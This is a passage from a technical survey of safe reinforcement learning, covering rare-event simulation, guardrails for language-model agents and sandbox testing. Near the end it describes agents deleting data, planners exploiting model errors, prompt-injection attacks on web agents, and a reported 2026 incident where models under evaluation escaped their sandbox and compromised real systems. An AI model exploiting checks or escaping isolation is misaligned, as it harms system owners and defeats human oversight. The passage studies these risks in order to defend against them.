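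Costs during training were much higher. On the first task, SPOWL's cost averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 over 5 million steps. SafeDreamer's total was about 80,000. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur before SPOWL has learned a good policy. Both agents are useful where a violation does little harm, but neither has been shown to avoid catastrophes from the first episode.

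### Signs of exploitation in training logs

The clearest sign of exploitation is a predicted cost that falls while the real cost does not. To see it, a designer must record the model's prediction for each policy before running that policy, then compare the two numbers. Here is an invented log of the delivery robot's kerb scrapes:

| Episodes | Predicted scrapes per trip | Real scrapes per trip |
|---|---|---|
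| 1–100 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 201–300 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 301–400 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

For the first 200 episodes, the predictions are slightly too low, but the robot is improving. After that, the predicted number of scrapes per trip keeps falling while the real number levels off. With about 0.7 scrapes per trip, an average over 100 trips typically varies by only 0.08, so chance does not explain the final gap of 0.6. If the gap closes after the model trains on the new trips, the likely cause was the change in the robot's behaviour. If it remains, that suggests bad labels or something the model cannot represent.

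*Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and real returns in the same way on one simulated task, with ten test episodes for each of three training runs, and found only small differences. It attributes their small size to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step.

Tests need to include the policies that the planner has actually optimised. *WoVR+* (2026) compared success rates in a learned model and on a real robot for six task-policy pairs, with 120 trials of each pair in each setting. It found a correlation of 0.97, but made the comparison before training any policy in the model. A policy trained in it later could still exploit errors that the tested policies never encountered.

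Another test is to double the planner's rounds of search. If the predicted cost falls but the real results get worse, the planner is exploiting the model. Tian and colleagues suggest running about 50 problems and carrying out the plan after each round, which is safe only in a simulator or where failures are harmless.

Designers also need to check whether a less optimistic model is better. In one experiment in *World Models Dream of Success*, training on new failures reduced the model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but it lowered the predicted value of successful actions as well as failing ones. Average optimism alone would make this look like progress. Logging predictions separately for successful and failing actions shows whether the model still predicts higher values for the successful ones.

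When catastrophes are rare, the real cost is usually zero whether or not the planner is exploiting the model. The designer therefore needs to log a related quantity that varies from trip to trip, such as how far the robot stops from the edge of the dock. If the model predicts 50 centimetres and the real distance shrinks from 45 to 30 to 15 over successive weeks, the designer can stop the robot before it falls.

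## Making rare events frequent in simulation, for training and for testing

The delivery robot has a catastrophe on one short-route trip in 1,000, so a simulator that copies the route faithfully spends 99.9% of its time on trips where nothing goes wrong. A designer who controls the simulator can make the catastrophe happen more often. The results then describe a world more dangerous than the real one. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

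weight = probability of the result in reality / probability of the result in the simulation.

### Weighting the results back

Suppose the true risk is p = 0.001 and the designer estimates it from N = 10,000 simulated trips. With plain sampling, about 10 trips end in catastrophe. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the typical relative error of such an estimate as

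√((1 − p) / (pN)).

Here this is √(0.999/10), or about 32%, so an estimate of 0.0007 or 0.0013 would be unremarkable.

Now suppose the simulator makes 10% of trips end in catastrophe, or about 1,000 of the 10,000. Each catastrophe gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.01/10,000 = 0.001, which matches the true risk. The relative error falls to √(0.9/1,000), or about 3%. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million trips to do as well. For a risk of one in a billion, plain sampling would need 100 billion trips to reduce the relative error to 10%.

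Small weights also allow a tighter guarantee on the estimate's error. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier to set the width of an exploration bonus, applies to weighted results too, with the largest weight as the range R. If the largest weight is 0.01, an estimate from 10,000 trips is within 0.00014 of the true risk with 95% probability. With plain sampling, R is 1 and the error bound is 0.014, which is 14 times the risk itself. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a finite-sample guarantee of this kind.

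In the ideal case, the simulator produces only catastrophes, each kind in proportion to how often it really happens. Every run then has a weight of exactly p, the probability of a catastrophe, so a single run is enough to estimate p without error. Nobody can set this up without already knowing p, but many of the methods below are designed to come close to this ideal.

### How a bad choice makes the estimate worse

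Suppose half of the robot's risk comes from wheels that jam in hot weather and half from ice, so each has a probability of 0.0005 per trip. The designer knows only about the jams and simulates mostly hot days. Jams then happen on 10% of simulated trips, with a weight of 0.005, but ice accidents happen on only 1 simulated trip in 200,000, with a weight of 100.

About 95% of the time, 10,000 simulated trips include no ice accident. The estimate is then about 0.0005, half the true risk, and its error, as estimated from the spread of the results, is only 3%. The rest of the time, a single ice accident adds 100/10,000 = 0.01, and the estimate is more than ten times the true risk. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but the typical relative error is 224%, compared with 32% for plain sampling. If the designer simulates no cold days, the average over many repetitions is also wrong.

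*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even though the simulation produces more of the rare events. One safeguard is *defensive* importance sampling, which draws some of the runs from the real distribution. If half of the robot's trips are ordinary, no result can have a weight above 2, and the error falls back to about 32%. In this case that is no better than plain sampling, but it avoids a much larger error.

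Long episodes make the weights harder to control. If the simulator changes the noise at each of 100 steps, the weight of a trip is the product of 100 ratios. A ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of about 13,800, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. A few trips can therefore dominate the estimate.

### Training on rare events the designer knows

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, used importance sampling to help an agent learn. They considered rare events that happen whatever the agent does, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. The designer must know which events matter and how likely they really are, and must be able to change their probability in the simulator, but doesn't need to know anything else about the environment.

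Their algorithm, REASA, weights each result before learning from it and adjusts the simulated probability of the event as it goes:

simulated probability = T / (T + U).

T is the size of the rare event's average contribution to the value of the current state, and U is the same quantity for ordinary events. For the short route, T is 0.001 × 9,998, or about 10, and U is 0.999 × 2, or about 2, so the simulator should produce a catastrophe on T/(T + U), or 83%, of trips. After weighting, each catastrophe counts as −12 and each ordinary trip as +12, and the average over all trips is −8, the true value of the route. The weighted results vary so much less than the raw rewards of −9,998 and 2 that the robot needs about 1/1,250 as many trips for the same accuracy.

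The first experiment used environments with ten ordinary states, linked at random, and one rare state that the agent entered with probability 0.001. REASA was more accurate than TD(λ), a standard method for learning values from experience, even though TD(λ) received 2,300 times as many steps of experience. REASA also did nearly as well as an earlier algorithm that needed to know and control every transition probability.

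The second task was to predict the return of a telecommunications network linking ten cities over ten years. The network had no spare links, so a single failure left some traffic undelivered, at a large penalty. REASA quickly settled on an estimate, which TD(λ) reached much more slowly and with large fluctuations. Both experiments used a fixed policy, so they show that an agent can evaluate a policy faster this way but don't test whether it can find a better one.

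### Learning where to sample

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) drops the assumption that the designer knows which events matter. It alternates between improving the policy using weighted results and adjusting the simulator's settings, such as wind or friction, to make the policy updates less variable. Rare events with huge penalties cause much of that variability, so the simulator starts to produce them more often.

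The main test was mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 1 episode in 100, the landscape shifted, which changed when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and all penalties were multiplied by 1,000. OFFER did far better overall than a baseline that used the same policy updates without adjusting the simulator. Averaged over 48 runs, the baseline improved on ordinary episodes but made almost no overall progress, because the rare episodes accounted for most of the penalty.

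In one version of this task, the car received a signal indicating which landscape it was in. In another, it had no signal and had to find one policy for both landscapes. OFFER again did much better, and it soon caught up with the baseline even on ordinary episodes. OFFER also learned to avoid a wall that was occasionally close to a simulated robot arm, a task the baseline never solved.

According to *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2019), OFFER needs a full model of the environment's transitions to compute its weights, and the weights can become unstable if the settings affect anything after the start of an episode.

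### Choosing the simulator's settings by Bayesian optimisation

Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2018), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, avoided weights by fitting a Gaussian process to the simulator's results. Their method, ALOQ, predicts the return of any policy under any setting, for example a certain driving speed at a certain level of friction. It then averages these predictions over the settings according to their real probabilities. In each round, ALOQ

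1. picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of average return (the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation);
2. picks the setting that would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average return;
3. simulates this combination, updates the Gaussian process, and tests the best policy found so far once more.

The researchers first tested ALOQ on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. In one task a wall might be close by, and in another a joint had a 5% chance of breaking at some angles. TRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, could solve both tasks when the rare events were left out. When they were included, it quickly settled on a poor policy and had not recovered after 10,000 simulated trials. ALOQ found policies that avoided the wall and the dangerous angles.

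In a third task, the friction in the joints was unknown and too much torque could break one. Out of 1,000 test episodes, 0.2% went very badly with ALOQ's policy, compared with 4.2% for a policy designed for the single most likely friction and 5.5% for a version of ALOQ that chose its settings at random. The comparison with the random version isolates the benefit of choosing settings deliberately. But 0.2% is still twice the risk on the delivery robot's short route, and the estimate is based on about two episodes.

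ALOQ also chose a gait for a six-legged robot that might have damaged or missing legs, and a version of this gait worked on the real robot. However, ALOQ can handle only policies with few parameters. Fingerprint Policy Optimisation (FPO) extends the idea to large neural networks. Its Gaussian process predicts how good the policy will be after one training update, given the simulator's settings and a "fingerprint" of the current policy. The fingerprint is the average and spread of the states the policy visits or the actions it takes. FPO then trains with the settings predicted to produce the best next policy. It does not reweight the training results to correct for this choice of settings, so its updates are biased, but it evaluates each new policy using the settings' real probabilities.

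FPO was tested on three simulated tasks:

- An agent had to get as close as possible to a cliff whose position varied, and lost 5,000 points if it fell. FPO earned more than TRPO alone, ALOQ and EPOpt, a method that trains on the worst of a set of randomly chosen episodes.
- A running half-cheetah could earn a large bonus in 2% of episodes by running twice as fast as usual. TRPO alone and OFFER ignored the bonus, while FPO learned to pursue it.
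- A four-legged "ant" had a 5% chance of damage if it ran above a certain speed. TRPO alone and EPOpt got worse after about 750 updates, because they learned to run fast without seeing enough damage to learn what it cost. FPO did not have this problem.

On the ant task, fixing the probability of damage anywhere between 30% and 70% eventually led to an equally good policy, though learning was slower at first. So if the designer already knows about an event, most of the benefit may come from simply making it frequent.

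| Rare event | Real frequency | Frequency chosen for training |
|---|---|---|
| A network link fails (REASA) | once in 1,460 days | once in 54 days |
| The landscape shifts (OFFER) | 1% of episodes | about 80% with a signal, 90% without |
| Bonus for running faster (FPO) | 2% of episodes | 50%, later about 60% |
| Damage at high speed (FPO) | 5% | about 50% |

Weighting matters most when the agent cannot tell that the rare event is happening. A robot with a thermometer can learn separately what to do on icy days, and the best action on those days does not depend on how many there are. Without a thermometer, the robot needs a single policy for all days. If half of its training days are icy and the results are not weighted to match the real frequency of ice, it will avoid the bridge even where ice is so rare that crossing is worth the risk.

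### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

To repair an agent, a designer needs realistic examples of failure, and any search that produces them will do. Deciding whether to release the agent requires an estimate of the probability of failure, which must weight the simulated failures correctly and cover every important kind. A method can therefore be excellent for guiding repairs but useless for deciding on release.

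*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a method for finding an agent's catastrophic failures and estimating how often they occur. An adversary picks situations in which the agent is likely to fail, and the method corrects for this choice to give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. A good agent fails too rarely for the adversary to learn from, so the method trains the adversary on related but less robust agents, and it can reuse data from the agent's own training. On humanoid control and simulated driving, it found catastrophic failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days. It works best if a good agent fails in the same situations as a weaker one. For example, a fully trained delivery robot might go off the dock only because it drives faster than any earlier version, and data from those versions would not help predict this failure.

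Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, let the adversary intervene at every step. Their method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), treats sensor noise or the behaviour of other drivers as the adversary's actions. It learns the probability v(s) of failure from each state s and changes the probability of each disturbance to

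real probability × v(next state) / v(current state).

Suppose the delivery robot has a failure risk of 0.001, and a gust with a real probability of 1% would raise that risk to 0.05. The simulator should produce the gust with probability 0.01 × 0.05/0.001 = 50%. If the estimates of v were perfect, every simulated trip would end in failure with a weight of exactly 0.001.

The hardest test was a car turning left across the path of another vehicle, where the real crash rate was 1.7 in a million. APE produced crashes in 75% of its runs and settled on an estimate after about 1,000 episodes. Plain sampling would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one crash. A baseline using the cross-entropy method produced crashes more often than APE, but its estimate of the crash rate was practically zero. Xu and colleagues suspect the baseline concentrated on only some of the ways to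 crash.

APE's estimates were rough, averaging about 2.8 in a million over five runs with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. The baseline's false estimate of zero had a smaller overall error because it was off by only 1.7 in a million. A tester who ranked the methods by that error would therefore choose the baseline, even though it missed the danger.

Corso and colleagues demonstrate the problem of missed failures on a pendulum that random pushes can knock over to the left or right, with a probability of about 2 in 100,000. Their algorithm first counts near-falls as failures, then gradually tightens the definition, so that it always has examples to learn from. In 50,000 simulated episodes, plain sampling produces one fall on average, and its estimates of that probability were off by an average of 103%. With a single sampling distribution, the algorithm tended to find falls to only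 one side, and its estimates were 51% too low. With two distributions, each could specialise in one side, and the average error fell to 10%. In early experiments, the method failed when there were many disturbances to control at once.

*Subset simulation* also uses near misses, but it multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot comes within 50 centimetres of the dock's edge on 10% of trips, within 20 centimetres on 10% of those, and goes over on 10% of those. The risk of going over on any trip is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. With 1,000 runs for each of the three stages, the relative error of this estimate can be as low as 16%, compared with 58% for 3,000 plain runs. The method suits failures that develop gradually, like approaching the dock's edge, but it doesn't help with a wheel that jams without warning, since there are no near misses to use.

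### Tests of automated driving

Most earlier work on finding rare failures in automated driving used simple academic driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while noise distorted the truck's position estimate. The truck never collided in 2,000 plain runs, which took 26 hours. By the rule of three, the collision risk could still be as high as 0.15% per cut-in.

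The first method, adaptive stress testing, trains an adversary to choose the noise and rewards it for causing collisions while keeping the noise as probable as possible. It caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. But these collisions tended to follow similar patterns and relied on very improbable noise. The second method trains a generative model on the noise patterns that brought the vehicles closest together, then repeats the process. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied, and the noise was about as probable as in ordinary runs.

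Both figures come from noise chosen to be dangerous, so neither estimates the truck's real collision risk. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the truck's planner. They also grouped the adversary's noise patterns into three types, which could help engineers trace failures to specific flaws in perception. The noise was based on a limit that an acceptable sensor must meet rather than on measurements of a real sensor, so the test could miss failures caused by sensor errors that take a different form.

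*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises work that reports failure rates without statistical evidence that they reflect the real world. It also warns against counting the same failure more than once. In one set of 52 scenarios, only four were distinct, and the rest differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, found that practitioners already use techniques similar to subset simulation. They named the large number of variables in a traffic scene as a key limitation.

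### Events the simulator does not contain

These methods only multiply the probability of events that the simulator can already produce. If the simulator contains no ice, the estimated risk from ice is zero under any settings.

The designer also has to supply the real probabilities. If the bridge ices over on 1 day in 500 but the designer enters 1 in 5,000, the estimated risk from ice is ten times too low. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error. Frank and colleagues assume that the true rate is known and expect that learning it from data would be difficult in practice.

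A learned model can simulate events that appear in its data or follow from its structure. Suppose the model includes the physical rule that stopping distance is inversely proportional to friction. If the robot stops within 1 metre on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the model predicts 6 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. The designer can then simulate ice even if the robot has never encountered it, but must use weather records to estimate how often it occurs. A neural network trained only on dry roads has no such rule for predicting stopping distances on ice.

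An adversary that searches inside a learned model can exploit the model's errors, as a planner does. It may find failures that could never happen in reality. These waste time, but a more trusted simulator can often rule them out. Failures missing from the model are more serious, because the search gives no sign of them.

### When looking for the missing event is the danger

Directed exploration can help fill these gaps. In simulation, a designer can search for situations where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, and collect better data about them or ask a person to judge them, as ReQueST does. In the real world, once an exploring robot has seen the unfenced dock from a safe distance, the designer can add the dock to the simulator and simulate thousands of falls from it.

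This does not help with an event that the robot can discover only by experiencing it, and cautious exploration does not solve the problem. If the models' predictions about a danger differ, the exploration bonus draws the robot toward it while the safety constraint keeps the robot away, but if none of the models includes the danger, the constraint does not keep the robot away and the bonus gives it no particular incentive to investigate.

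The designer then needs a less damaging way to produce the same event. An engineer can test the brakes on ice at walking pace, in a frozen, level yard with nothing to fall into, and use the measured friction to simulate the bridge. A workshop can study the jammed wheel by rolling a single wheel across a piece of track 30,000 times, which would produce about 30 jams without destroying any robots.

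## Applying these methods to language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers now use these models to run agents that browse websites, write code and operate other software. An agent asked to free up disk space may delete a company's only customer database, and one asked to clear an inbox may send a message that nobody can retract.

These agents can also use a model to check an action before taking it. But the guarantees for robots rely on four things that software agents usually lack.

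The first is a measured state. A few numbers describe a robot's position and speed, but the result of a language-model agent's click may depend on records the agent can't see. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about text games, where the contents of a closed drawer affect what happens next even though the agent has never read about them.

In software, a small change to an action can also change its result drastically. Braking at 1.1 metres per second is much like braking at 1.0, but "delete the test database" and "delete the live database" differ by one word and have very different results.

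Language-model agents also lack a calibrated set of plausible models. A Gaussian process gives error bars with its predictions, but a language model typically describes the outcome in words, such as "the record will be archived", with no reliable measure of how wrong that description could be.

Finally, language-model agents rarely have a specified cost function. Somebody has to decide which changes to files, accounts and messages count as harm, and the usual substitute is a written policy that another language model interprets.

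### Predicting the result of a click

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, used a language model as the learned model. It has read enough about websites to guess what most buttons do. Their agent, WebDreamer, repeats four steps:

1. It proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. It describes in words how the page would change after each remaining action.
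3. It scores each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averages several such scores.
4. It takes the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and starts again.

The table compares its success rates with those of an agent that doesn't plan and one that searches by trying actions on the real pages and backtracking. Dreamer-7B is a smaller model that the team trained on 3.1 million web interactions.

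| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Search on real pages | 26.2% | – | – |

Searching on real pages worked slightly better, but it took about 13 minutes per shopping task, compared with 3 for WebDreamer. It also requires resetting the website to undo actions, and the live sites in the other two benchmarks can't be reset. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and scored the proposed actions directly, most of the improvement disappeared, so the simulation helped. However, the gain on Mind2Web-Live was only five tasks and could be due to chance.

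These success rates don't measure whether WebDreamer avoided harm. It scores actions only on progress, so an action that deletes something important along the way can still count as "on track". WebDreamer also worked best when it simulated only one step ahead. With two or three steps, its simulations used buttons that were not on the predicted page, and all the plans began to look reasonable. Like SMBPO, it can therefore miss disasters that take many steps to develop.

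### How often the predictions are right

A language model predicts the consequences of actions better after training on recorded interactions, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes. Li and colleagues measured how often a model predicted the environment's next response exactly. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65% of the time with no examples and 77% with three examples. A much smaller model trained on 40,000 recorded episodes was right 99.9% of the time. The same kind of small model reached only 79% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 49% on the outputs of software tools.

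Exact matching is a strict test because it counts harmless differences in wording as errors. But a model with a 79% chance of being right at each step, independently of the others, would predict ten steps in a row correctly only about 10% of the time.

Li and colleagues also let agents act inside the trained model, then replayed their actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded about 96% as often as actions chosen in the real environment, compared with 67% in WebShop. The open web is more like WebShop than ALFWorld, so planning there is likely to involve frequent errors.

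Accurate predictions help only if the agent uses them well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models optional access to a simulator. For games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so prediction errors can't explain why most of the models did worse on average with access to it. Across these tasks and a set of visual questions, some agents consulted the simulator less than 1% of the time, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 4, so newer ones may do better.

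### Checking proposed actions for harm

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) blocks harmful actions by predicting their consequences. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a Python project upgrades the computer's own copy of Python. The project now runs, but other programs that need the old version stop working, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system. A check of only the immediate result would probably allow the upgrade.

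SafePred converts safety documents into a list of rules. For each proposed action, a language model describes the immediate effect on the screen and the likely long-term effect on the task, then lists the rules the action would break. A fixed formula turns this list into a risk score. If the score is too high, SafePred blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation of the problem, and the agent then revises its plan.

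SafePred raised the share of tasks without a rule violation from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and from 55% to 98% on WASP, where attackers hide instructions in web pages. HarmonyGuard, which judges actions without predicting their consequences, reached 93% on both. A language model judged whether the agent had broken a rule, so these figures include that model's mistakes.

The evidence about delayed harm is weaker. Compliance on the long-term tasks rose from 93.2% to 100%, but these percentages imply only 44 tasks, so the agent complied on just three more. By the rule of three, zero violations in 44 tasks is still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 7%. Chen and colleagues also report that the agent completed 35% of the long-term tasks, but their other totals imply 25%, only slightly above the 23% without a guardrail.

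In a separate test, SafePred labelled individual steps as safe or unsafe with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe steps. If these errors were independent, a harmless 20-step task would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether the predictions themselves make agents safer. They gave agents no predictions, optional predictions or an enforced check that blocked risky actions. The table gives the agents' safety and task-completion scores, out of 100, on a benchmark of digital office work.

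| Model | No predictions: safety / completion | Optional: safety / completion | Enforced: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The enforced check improved safety for all four models, while optional predictions improved it for only two. On simulated household tasks, however, the enforced check increased the share of tasks completed safely for Gemini but reduced it for the other three. With the check, the models processed 6.3 times as much text on the office tasks and 3.2 times as much on the household tasks.

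Zhao and colleagues also asked models to predict which later actions in recorded tasks would break a rule. Several models missed many more violations when predicting further ahead, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy is a poor measure of a safety check when violations are rare, because if 1 action in 100 breaks a rule, a model that never gives a warning is 99% accurate.

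In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to Qwen with irrelevant text. Its safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. They conclude that agents can become safer without using the content of the predictions. But the replacement left the risk judgement unchanged, so the check could still block dangerous actions. The result suggests that blocking provides most of the protection, while the explanation helps the agent find another way to finish its task.

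When the researchers reversed the judgements as well, the completion score fell to 13.7 and the safety score rose to 90.1, probably because the agent could do very little and so broke few rules. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

### A bound on harm over many hypotheses

None of these guardrails comes with a guarantee. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive one that doesn't require a measured state or smoothness. It starts from a list of theories, each of which gives a probability for every possible observation and for harm after every action. The agent updates the probability of each theory as it collects data, then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if

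its probability ≥ α × the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

Provided that α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, the following holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ:

true risk of harm ≤ highest risk predicted by any theory the agent keeps.

Suppose an agent is about to run a clean-up script, and α is 0.05:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted risk of harm | Kept? |
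|---|---|---|---|
| The script works on a test copy | 0.60 | 0.001 | Yes |
| It deletes only old logs | 0.30 | 0.01 | Yes |
| It deletes records still in use | 0.08 | 0.4 | Yes |
| It deletes the backups too | 0.02 | 0.9 | No |

The average predicted risk is about 0.05, but the bound is 0.4. With a limit of 0.1, an agent would run the script if it used the average but not if it used the bound. Robots use the same pessimism over plausible models, but here the models can be any kind of theory.

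The proof relies on data rarely counting heavily against the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability the agent assigns to that theory never falls below δ times its initial value, so the agent always keeps it.

The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the agent can calculate the probabilities exactly and that its data contain information about what counts as harm. A simpler version for independent data uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted risk. It holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give the number needed.

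Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on a bandit problem with ten arms. The agent knew ten yes-or-no features of each arm but not which features increased the reward, which left 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a certain threshold made the bandit explode and ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety.

Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. Since all 1,024 theories were equally likely at the start, the theorem guarantees nothing once α reaches about 0.001.

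The risk limit applied to each action separately, so a limit of 10% would allow a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 actions.

The main objection is that the bound may be too cautious to be useful. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 0.01, α must be below 1 in 100 million, so a far-fetched theory can block an action unless the data have practically ruled it out. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

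They also acknowledge that calculating the probabilities and finding the most cautious theory may take too much computation. They hope neural networks can approximate both steps, but errors in the networks could invalidate the bound. An agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate, which is another form of model exploitation.

### Exploration bonuses in language-model training

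Since 2025, researchers have also used exploration bonuses when training language models with reinforcement learning, mainly for reasoning tasks such as mathematics. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that these tasks usually reward only a correct final answer, and that most exploration comes from randomness in choosing the next piece of text. A model that always tries similar solutions to a hard problem may never earn a reward.

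Visit counts work poorly for long answers, as they do for camera images. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead calculates a diversity bonus from the model's internal representation of each answer. *Count Counts* (2025) adapts the count-based bonus to reasoning and filters out irrelevant novelty, for example by giving no bonus for code in a mathematics task without tools.

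*CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for answers to which it assigned low probability, but caps the bonus at |r|/κ, where r is the ordinary reward and κ is a constant. With κ = 4, an answer with a reward of 1 can receive a bonus of at most 0.25, and an answer with a reward of 0 receives none.

These limits stop the bonus from overwhelming the ordinary reward, but they are not safety constraints. That matters little in mathematics, where a wrong answer does no damage. An agent with access to real files and accounts, however, could earn a bonus for a command it has never tried, whether the command lists the files or deletes them. Such an agent would need a separate limit on harm, like the cost budgets in DOPE and ActSafe.

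### When the test environment is not closed

Developers can let an agent make mistakes in a *sandbox*, a computer environment isolated from real systems. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

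Methods that let an agent cause catastrophes in simulation rely on the agent staying inside the simulation. A delivery robot can't drive out of a simulated street, but a software agent may be able to leave its sandbox and act on real systems. The designer of a capable software agent therefore has to treat escape as a catastrophe in itself and guard against it before training begins.
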